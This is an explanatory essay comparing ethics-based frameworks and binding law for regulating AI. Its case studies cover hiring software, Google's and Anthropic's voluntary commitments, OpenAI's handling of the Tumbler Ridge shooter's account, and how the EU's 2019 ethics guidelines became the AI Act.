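# Ethics-Based Frameworks or Hard Law: How Governments Regulate the Use of AI, and the Case for and against Each

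## What ethics-based frameworks and hard law are

Governments have two broad tools for influencing how companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence. In an ethics-based framework, a government asks firms to follow values such as fairness and accountability, with no legal penalty for those that decline. With hard law, a legislature creates duties, and a court or regulator can impose consequences on anyone who breaches them. Most countries use some of each. In *Emerging Global AI Regulation Approaches*, a lecture of October 2026, the policy scholar Juan David Gutiérrez distinguishes ten approaches rather than two. He also cites a count of 204 laws mentioning AI that 39 countries passed between 2016 and 2024, more than half of them from 2022 on. A law can mention AI without regulating it, so the count is a better measure of legislators' attention than of the limits on firms.

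### One value, written four ways

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, and both the employer and the seller agree that the ranking should be fair. What that commits them to depends on who writes down the fairness requirement and in what form.

The loosest frameworks state principles. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), last revised in 2024 by the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries, calls on everyone who builds or runs an AI system to respect non-discrimination, equality and fairness. It is a political commitment without legal force. UNESCO (2021), the United Nations body for education, science and culture, recommended that states apply a similar text "on a voluntary basis", under which developers and users should make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid discriminatory outcomes. An employer can learn from either text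 that bias matters, but not how to measure it or what level is unacceptable.

A voluntary code addresses the software more directly. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and AI, published one for this kind of product, *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2023). It separates the responsibilities of the firm that develops a hiring tool from those of the employer that deploys it. It rules out secret use in decisions to hire or dismiss, and it provides for tests of whether the tool suits its purpose and whether it is biased. In August 2026 the Forum released a new version with five makers of employment software, including LinkedIn and Workday. According to its announcement, *FPF and Leading Companies Release Risk Assessment Framework and Updated Best Practices*, the Forum updated the code because employers now use generative AI and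 agents that carry out several steps of work with varying human oversight. The code tells a vendor roughly what to do. A vendor that ignores it may lose customers, but no inspector enforces it.

In the third version, a legislature enacts one sentence, that hiring tools must not disadvantage protected groups, and leaves engineers at a standards body to decide which error rates to compare and on how much data. A vendor that follows the standard can presume it has met the legal duty, while one that prefers another method must show that its method works as well. The European Union's AI Act uses this arrangement. Such a standard could draw on existing work. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, lists a project on algorithmic bias, P7003, among fourteen AI standards that the engineering society IEEE had approved for drafting. An IEEE standard is as voluntary as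 the Forum's code unless a statute gives it legal weight.

The last version of the example is a statutory duty. The National Law Review's *Illinois Anti-Discrimination Law to Address AI Goes Into Effect* (2025) explains that, from 1 January 2026, employers in Illinois may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected classes in recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal. The test is the effect, so an employer can break the law even if it meant no harm. In the example, the duty also carries a fine for each breach.

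The principle and the code are soft law. Marchant defines soft law as any instrument that sets substantive expectations government cannot directly enforce, including professional guidelines, private standards and certification schemes. The Illinois duty is hard law. The statute with an industry standard attached is co-regulation, in which the law sets the goal and industry helps write the rules to meet it. *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* (2021), an article from the University of Zürich's law faculty, assigns co-regulation to cases where private rules fall short of what society needs and some of the basics should not be left to private actors.

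The word "directly" matters in Marchant's definition because soft law, though voluntary, can be enforced indirectly through other laws or contracts. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that publicly adopts a code and then ignores it. In an injury lawsuit, a court could treat a firm's failure to follow a well-known IEEE standard as evidence of carelessness. Insurers can make compliance a condition of cover, and customers can require it in their contracts.

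### Three dimensions of hardness

Political scientists and lawyers worked out a more exact vocabulary for treaties, and it transfers well to domestic rules. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, with Duncan Snidal among the five authors, measure a rule on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which the rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct that it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Their model of a hard rule is a statutory cap on emissions of a pollutant, which scores high on all three. For the hiring tool, the scores come out roughly like this:

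| Version of "fairness" | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD or UNESCO principle | None in law | Low | No outside body can rule on a firm's conduct |
| Future of Privacy Forum code | None in law | Moderate | None |
| Statute plus industry standard | Binding goal, optional standard | High | Standards body writes the detail; regulator or court enforces |
| Illinois duty | Binding | Clear on the result, silent on the method | Courts and state authorities |

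The dimensions vary independently, as the second and fourth rows show. The Illinois statute binds employers but gives them less guidance on how to test software than the voluntary code gives vendors. A vague law can still be hard. Abbott and colleagues cite the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which is imprecise but backed by strong courts that supply the precision later, case by case. They regard such laws as virtually as hard as precise ones, and consider the combination a common and effective answer to uncertainty. A precise law with little outside enforcement is weaker. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, is binding and quite precise, but almost no third party has authority to apply it. In Abbott and colleagues' rough ranking, obligation counts most, then delegation, then precision.

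Rules can also harden over time. In 1985, governments adopted a convention to protect the ozone layer that was binding but mostly general. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set detailed limits. They later added a procedure for dealing with countries that failed to comply.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave strictness and compliance out of this scheme. A non-binding declaration could match a statute word for word, so a "hard" rule does not necessarily demand more than a soft one. They leave out compliance so that researchers can still ask whether harder rules change behaviour. They also do not treat more legalization as better in itself.

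### Why timing is hard

Much of the case for starting with principles rests on the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than legislatures can write rules for it. Marchant argued in January 2019 that AI was developing far too fast for any traditional regulatory system to keep up. He added that it cuts across industries and the jurisdictions of many agencies, and that competing governments hesitate to slow a new technology. He expected no comprehensive regulation for some time unless a disaster prompted it. The European Union passed its AI Act five years later without such a disaster.

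The hiring code is a small example of the pacing problem. It was written for one generation of software in 2023 and had to be revised for another in 2026. A statute that prescribed bias tests for the 2023 tools would have needed the same revision, and a parliament would have had to pass it. The Illinois duty is less exposed because it applies to discriminatory effects whatever software produces them. The pacing problem therefore seems to depend mostly on how precise a rule is, and less on whether it is binding. But employers under a vague duty have to wait for the courts to decide what it means.

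A second difficulty would remain even if parliaments acted quickly. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in a 1980 book on the social control of technology, and Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, society could still change it, but too little is known about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". The car is the standard example. In 1908 its makers could easily have changed the design, but nobody could have predicted what exhaust from millions of cars would do to city air. For a hiring tool, the early stage is a pilot at a few firms, with too few applicants to reveal a pattern of harm. By the late stage, employers have dismissed the recruiters who used to read applications, and vendors have revenue to protect.

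People on both sides of the argument can use the Collingridge dilemma. Those who favour principles stress that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, while those who favour law stress that the technology is hard to change once it is entrenched. Collingridge's own remedies don't fully match either position. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, avoid dependence on any single one, and prefer choices they could later correct.

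The dilemma is also less severe than its bluntest versions suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks fairly well. They did best when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with pollutants from a new kind of engine, and when engineers could build precaution into the system, as in civil aviation. They struggled with risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". AI as a whole seems to fit that last description, but bias in hiring is an older and better-known wrong, so the dilemma may be much more severe for some uses of AI than for others.

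### The claims on each side

Advocates of principles claim first that soft law is quick to make and easy to change because it doesn't require formal rulemaking. For example, the OECD's expert group first met in September 2018, and ministers adopted the finished principles the following May. When the definition of an AI system needed an update in 2023, the responsible committee approved new wording on 16 October and the OECD's Council adopted it on 8 November. Few statutes are passed or amended that quickly. But these dates show only how fast the OECD adopted the text, and that speed matters only if firms also change their conduct sooner than a law would have made them.

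The next claim for principles is that they reach further than statutes, because a statute generally stops at the border, while a principle can apply wherever a product is used. Pasqua reports in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* that more than 40 countries have endorsed the OECD principles, and that the organisation's database lists over 900 national policies and initiatives in line with them. This is good evidence that the principles influence governments, but it is not evidence about their effect on hiring software. A fair test of that would look at what vendors do in countries that have principles but no statute.

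Soft law might also let governments learn before they set binding rules. Pasqua calls it a "living laboratory" in which regulators can try out ideas such as algorithmic audits before they become law. Marchant recounts that a committee of Britain's House of Lords took this view in 2018, when it recommended an ethical code for AI that could later become the basis of a statute. But if nobody collects the results, or governments renew the voluntary period indefinitely, soft law only delays binding rules.

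The last argument for principles is that firms cooperate with them willingly. Firms that help to write a rule are more likely to accept it, according to *Artificial Intelligence ante portas*, and Marchant thinks soft law can make relations between firms and their critics less adversarial. He also concedes that companies sometimes use soft law to look as though they are dealing with a problem when they are not, a practice now known as ethics washing. It is hard to distinguish willing cooperation from ethics washing unless keeping a promise costs a firm money or delays a product.

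Supporters of hard law begin with enforcement. Marchant, who defends soft law as a second-best solution, calls unenforceability its "Achilles' heel" because nothing assures that any developer will comply. A statute is supposed to fix this with penalties, but they work only if an authority has the staff and the will to investigate, and if firms change their behavior as a result.

A related argument for law is that it puts competitors on equal terms. Under a voluntary code, a vendor that pays for bias tests competes with one that does not, and the vendor that skips them may still benefit from the industry's better reputation. *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* describes this as a free-rider problem, and Marchant says the "good guys" comply while the "bad guys" do not. A binding duty removes the advantage of skipping the tests if it covers all rivals and its fixed costs do not burden small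 vendors much more than large ones.

UNESCO's recommendation provides that "effective remedy should be available" against biased algorithmic decisions, but it cannot itself award a rejected job applicant compensation or an interview. Pasqua argues that only hard law can forbid an abusive use of AI and give its victims a remedy. Even under hard law, the applicant has to know that software rejected her and be able to show that it treated people like her worse. A right that applicants cannot find out they have, or cannot afford to use, would be weak support for Pasqua's claim.

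The remaining argument is about who has the authority to decide. Trading off accuracy in hiring against equal treatment is a political choice, and voters can remove a legislator who makes it badly, but they have no such power over a software company or a non-profit. The Zürich article therefore rates self-regulation as less democratically legitimate and warns that the groups it affects do not always take part in the decisions. Co-regulation complicates this argument because a parliament may vote for "fairness" and leave a committee of engineers, some of them employed by vendors, to decide how large a gap between groups still counts as fair.

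## Company principles and the charge of ethics washing

Critics modelled the term "ethics washing" on "greenwashing", the equivalent complaint about environmental claims. They disagree about whether ethics washing requires bad faith. *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (de Laat, 2021) quotes the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, who defines it as the "self-interested adoption of appearances of ethical behaviour" by technology companies. Other definitions consider only whether a firm did what it promised. This is easier to judge, because outsiders rarely know why a company adopted its principles.

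Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, described ethics in 2018 as an escape from regulation. In his view, as de Laat summarises it, companies use ethical language to weaken or hold off legislation, and ethics becomes a new form of industrial self-regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger later made a similar charge about a European Union expert group on which he had served. A firm could do what Wagner describes while keeping every promise it made, provided the promises were easy to keep and legislators accepted them in place of a statute.

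Bietti also thinks critics can go too far and dismiss all ethical argument as public relations because some companies use it that way. She calls this opposite mistake "ethics bashing". Someone who objects to a military contract or a bad law still needs a moral argument.

### Google's list of things it would not build

Google's principles began with a protest in 2018, when many employees objected to the company's work for the US Department of Defense on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement from an American privacy group, recounts that Google did not renew the contract. The company also published a set of AI Principles, in which it committed not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights. Because Google gave up a customer, the simplest version of the ethics-washing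 charge does not fit what it did that year.

The list of exclusions was also unusually precise. De Laat examined 19 AI companies that had published principles and found that all mentioned fairness and 18 mentioned transparency or explainability. He warns that such words leave ample room for interpretation. A promise not to build weapons is less open to interpretation, and a journalist could check it by reading one contract.

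On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard questions under the principles, such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year, and Google's product teams were free to ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days because people inside and outside the company objected to some of the members. Many commentators saw the episode as a clear case of ethics washing. Even with better-chosen members, the council would have had no power to stop a product.

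The exclusions lasted until 4 February 2025. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that Google removed a whole passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Asked for comment, a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

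In its AI principles, Google used to rule out technologies whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It now promises due diligence to align its work with those principles, along with user goals and social responsibility. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That may be too harsh, since due diligence can stop a bad project. But an outsider could have shown that Google broke the old rule by finding a single forbidden product, while showing a breach of the new one would require knowing how the company reached its decision.

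Google's pledge had stood for almost seven years, and the company changed it without needing anyone's consent or breaking any law. If the same pledge had been in a statute, Google would have had to persuade a legislature to repeal it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a more detailed promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and attached safeguards to each. For example, if a model became able to help substantially in making biological weapons, the company had to put stricter protections in place. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's coverage of the later change, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

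Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing staff to build classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The company activated the stricter protections in May 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Legislators in several places later drew on these frameworks.

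On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. The main reason it gave concerned competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers together, so if one stops while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME, in a remark repeated by the news site Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

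Another reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than the company expected. According to Anthropic, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited a judgement by the research institute RAND that the most demanding standard of protection against model theft is "currently not possible".

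Williams and Freund point out another problem with the old policy, one that Anthropic itself had already raised. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Any rule that lets a firm decide when its own duty begins has this weakness. A statute would have it too, unless someone other than the firm did the testing.

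The promise had never been absolute. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. A footnote in the next version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover a rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that the pause was binding.

Anthropic still promises to delay models under some conditions. If it has a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold the model back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it cannot yet do so itself. It has no duty to wait if a careless rival is level or ahead,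 which is the case that worries critics most. Instead it publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

Later revisions changed this only slightly. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification did not restore any of the earlier promise. A second revision that month gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

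Readers outside the company were divided over this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view but became more favourable. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

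"Ethics washing" seems the wrong description here. Anthropic did much of what it had promised, and it dropped its commitment to pause before any situation required a pause. But the voluntary promise was weakest where keeping it would have hurt the company most. Anthropic's own reasoning is close to the previous section's argument for law, that a binding duty puts rivals on equal terms. Anthropic now states in its policy that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Williams and Freund accept that reasoning and think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

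### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to a letter from the company's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company decided that she had broken the rules, but it did not contact the police.

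*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's standard for going to the police as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote that the company had seen no credible and imminent planning. The user later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. By the time O'Leary wrote, the company had loosened its criteria, because a person planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the original account to the police under the new criteria. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter, the Canadian radio station VOCM reported.

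On this account, OpenAI followed a bad policy, but the people suing the company give a different account. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes a claim that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) reports that, according to British Columbia's complaint, the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation, but if it is true, people inside OpenAI thought the standard required a call to the police, or should have.

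Lawsuits against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge have accumulated quickly. The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March (Associated Press, 2026), and seven families filed in federal court in San Francisco in April. Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that they accuse executives of putting the company's public image before public safety. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September to recover public money, including the costs of policing, health care and a replacement school. Their case was the 38th over Tumbler Ridge in the San Francisco court, according to a commentator's reading of the court papers in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026).

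Canada has no binding AI law, so the province had to find a legal basis elsewhere. Before suing tobacco and opioid companies, it passed statutes for that purpose in 2000 and 2018. This time, Sharma explains, it relies on California's common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. One of its eight claims draws on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision about a psychotherapist's duty when a patient threatens someone else. No court has applied that duty to an AI company.

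Another claim is based on OpenAI's public statements. Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly, even if they had no original duty to do it. The province argues that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect threats and refer them. It might have to show that the authorities or the public relied on what the company said, which may be difficult. If the claim succeeds, a voluntary policy will have acquired legal force after the event, and companies might respond by promising less.

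OpenAI has not yet answered the substance of the claims. It has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier ones, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

OpenAI holds much of the evidence about its own decision. The province asked for the shooter's chat history and the company refused, although it gave the logs to the police after a legal request. *AI GOVERNANCE* (CIVICUS Lens, 2026), an interview with the Harvard research fellow Caio Machado, reports that the province obtained them only by suing. The provincial privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported at the end of October that the company was contesting the order. Legal powers have not made disclosure quick, but without them the province could only have asked OpenAI for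 the records.

Machado objects to letting OpenAI set the threshold. The company can change it again, no independent body can review a decision, and the pledge doesn't apply to competitors. He notes that OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a figure that is little help in estimating how many threats the company missed or users it wrongly flagged.

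A law that simply required more reporting would also carry risks. Someone who discusses violence with a chatbot may be writing a novel or describing a fear, and a company that faces penalties for not reporting has an incentive to send doubtful cases to the police. Geist argues for more transparency instead of police reporting. Machado would accept a legal duty to report, with a clear threshold, human review and redress for people wrongly flagged. Both proposals require someone to weigh privacy against safety, but OpenAI would make less of that decision than it does now.

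### Why principles bind companies weakly

*Tarasoff* points to a comparison that the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made in 2019. Medicine has used ethical principles for decades with some success, and many AI frameworks borrow from them. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacks four things that make them work in medicine:

- **Common aims.** A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better. An AI developer serves an employer whose interests can differ from those of the people its product affects.
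- **Professional norms.** Doctors inherit a long tradition of what good practice looks like. Developers come from many backgrounds and have nothing comparable.
- **Methods.** Hospitals have tested ways of turning a principle such as consent into a procedure. AI companies are still inventing theirs.
- **Accountability.** A medical board can take away a doctor's licence. No equivalent body can stop a negligent developer from working.

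The gaps differ in how easily a company can close them. De Laat studied 24 committed AI companies through a web search and concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, particularly by building and giving away software tools for responsible AI. He rejects the charge that those firms were merely ethics washing. Their work helps with methods, but a free tool for detecting bias does not give outsiders the authority to make a company fix that bias. The material he found online is also better evidence of activity than of results. About ten of the 24 firms had publicly called for government regulation. This is some evidence against Wagner's account of companies using ethics to avoid regulation, although most of them wanted regulation to concentrate on high-risk uses, and a firm can ask for a law partly to shape it.

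In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a written code changes individual decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven ethical dilemmas from software work. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, and gave the others no such instruction. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

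The result counts against the idea that publishing good principles is enough. It is less relevant to a company policy that requires a safety test before release, because the participants answered questions on paper after a brief look at a general code, and nobody's job or bonus depended on the answers. Where Anthropic's early policy worked, it did so by requiring safeguards before a model could be launched.

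Few frameworks contain anything that strong. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, whose defence of soft law appeared in the previous section, collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI published around the world between 2001 and 2019. Only about three in ten publicly described any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Some of those mechanisms may never operate in practice, and the count could miss others that organisations keep internal.

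Another advantage large companies have is influence over what outsiders can learn about them, because they hold the usage data and pay for much of the research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among computer science faculty at four leading North American universities, more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Such funding does not prove that anyone altered a finding, but it makes it harder for a legislature to find an AI expert with no tie to the firms it wants to regulate.

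### What a published promise is still good for

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, proposes a narrower role for principles. His paper *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018) distinguishes hard ethics, the moral argument that helps people decide what the law should be, from soft ethics, which concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. For instance, a bank that complies with data protection law may still decide against a legal use of its customers' data. Floridi had Europe in mind, where a demanding data protection regulation was to apply from May 2018. His argument assumes that reasonable law already exists, so it supports adding principles to regulation but offers little support to a government that wants to replace regulation with them. Canada had no AI statute for OpenAI's ethics to supplement when the company's reviewers looked at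 the Tumbler Ridge account.

Where the law requires little, a published promise can still give people something to hold a company to. Employees are probably best placed to do this because they see what the company does. Google staff who protested in 2018 got a contract dropped even before there were any principles to cite. Anthropic now lets its staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and at least one recipient of the reports does not answer to the officer in charge of that policy. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These protections cover departures from the current policy, but they gave employees no veto when the company rewrote it.

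Investors have a harder time, because although shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, American courts often treat ethical language as too general to mislead anyone. In 2017 the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken its ethics code. The judges regarded the code as a set of aspirations, not a guarantee that everyone would follow it. Exact promises are harder to defend this way, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. Google's old list of applications it would not pursue would have given a plaintiff a firmer basis for a claim than its present commitment to due diligence.

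## How the European Union turned ethics guidelines into the AI Act

The European Union has tried both approaches. In April 2019, a group of experts working for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published voluntary ethics guidelines for AI. Five years later, the EU adopted the AI Act, a regulation that addresses many of the same issues and imposes fines for violations. The two texts share much of their vocabulary, so readers can trace which principles became legal duties and which remained advice.

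### The expert group and its red lines

The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, with 52 members. Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group's mandate called for non-binding guidelines and, separately, recommendations on policy and investment. The group published a draft in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations, and issued the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. It defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It derived seven requirements from four broad principles, then used the requirements to write a list of questions for developers to work through.

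Metzinger (2019), the philosopher who served on the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also counted trade associations as industry, which brought its share to 26 seats, exactly half. Some of the academics had commercial links too. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports extensive funding ties between large technology companies and many experts who advised the EU, including Luciano Floridi, whose idea of soft ethics appeared in the previous section.

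Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out citizen scoring, automated facial identification, AI systems that conceal what they are, and research on autonomous weapons. According to Klöver and Fanta, industry members then successfully pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the document. The final text discusses covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns".

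Metzinger called this ethics washing, which he defined as cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, though he also thought them the best in the world on the subject. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on passages that were left out of the guidelines.

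Smuha considers the charge misdirected. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and the group stated in them that it did not intend to replace or deter regulation. In June 2019 the same group recommended that the EU explore binding rules, including mandatory traceability and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. Every member signed the guidelines, although the rules allowed written dissents. Smuha adds that the group worked by consensus, so no interest could impose its views on the rest. But consensus also makes commitments easier to block than to add, and with half the seats, a united industry bloc could have denied any proposal a majority.

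Disagreements did not always follow those lines. The group also removed a section on the long-term risks of very advanced AI under pressure from two academics, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum. Klöver and Fanta report that both had threatened to withdraw.

Metzinger's definition concerns what happens to legislation, so later events bear on his charge. The guidelines did not replace a law. They may have delayed one slightly, since the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish them, but its policy recommendations were ready by the following June. The rest of the wait came from ordinary lawmaking. Ursula von der Leyen, then the incoming Commission president, promised legislative proposals within 100 days, but in February 2020 the Commission produced a discussion document, the White Paper on AI. Two months later, Metzinger and a fellow member of the group,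 Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### Risk tiers and fines

The Act imposes duties according to how much harm a use of AI could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels:

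- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act prohibits nine practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, follows in December 2026.
- **High risk.** Providers may sell these systems only if they meet detailed requirements. The category includes software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery.
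- **Limited risk.** The main duty is disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- **Minimal risk.** A spam filter, for example, has no specific duties under the Act.

The AI Act restored two of the abandoned red lines in some form. It bans social scoring and prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except in listed circumstances. It addresses covert AI by requiring disclosure. Autonomous weapons fall outside the Act, which does not cover systems built solely for military use.

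A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and the Commission enforces it directly. National authorities enforce most of the rest. EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the penalty articles as amended in 2026, gives these maximum fines:

| Breach | Larger companies: whichever is higher | Small and medium-sized companies |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | Whichever is lower |
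| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | Whichever is lower |
| False, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | Whichever is lower |
| Breach by a provider of a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% | No reduced cap |

A software company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined at most 3% of that, or €60 million, for breaching a duty for high-risk AI systems. A small vendor with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. The authority that sets the fine must consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate and whether the company cooperated. When the Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose model, it must also take account of voluntary commitments the company made in a code of practice, so these can affect the size of the fine.

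### Where the seven requirements went

The articles of the Act don't follow the order of the guidelines, and legislators published no official conversion table. But Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2022), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists the subjects of the main articles, and most of the seven requirements have a recognisable successor:

| Requirement in 2019 | Main articles on the same subject | What the Act leaves out or leaves to others |
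|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 (design for oversight), 26 (duties of deployers), 27 (impact on fundamental rights) | Most private deployers need no rights assessment |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9 (risk management), 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity) | Little, for high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 (quality of data) | Privacy itself, which data protection law covers |
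| Transparency | 11 and 12 (documentation and logs), 13 (information for deployers), 50 (disclosure), 86 (explanation of decisions) | Explaining the business model behind a system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (bias in data) | Diverse design teams and consultation of affected groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 (voluntary codes) | Almost everything |
| Accountability | 17 (quality management), 85 (complaints), 99 (fines) | Compensation for people harmed |

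The largest loss when the guidelines became law was in scope. The expert group addressed its seven requirements to everyone who develops or uses AI, whereas Articles 9 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems. A company that makes a recipe recommender has roughly the same freedom to ignore the principles as it had in 2019. Legislators acknowledged this in Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, where they recalled the guidelines and described the seven principles as non-binding.

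Under Article 95, the authorities are to encourage codes of conduct through which companies voluntarily apply parts of the guidelines to any AI system. Suggested subjects include environmental sustainability. The binding provisions on energy are limited. Developers of general-purpose models must record known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation, and the Commission must request standards on reducing the resources that high-risk systems consume. SDI Alliance, a group that campaigns for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the list of company obligations "meager".

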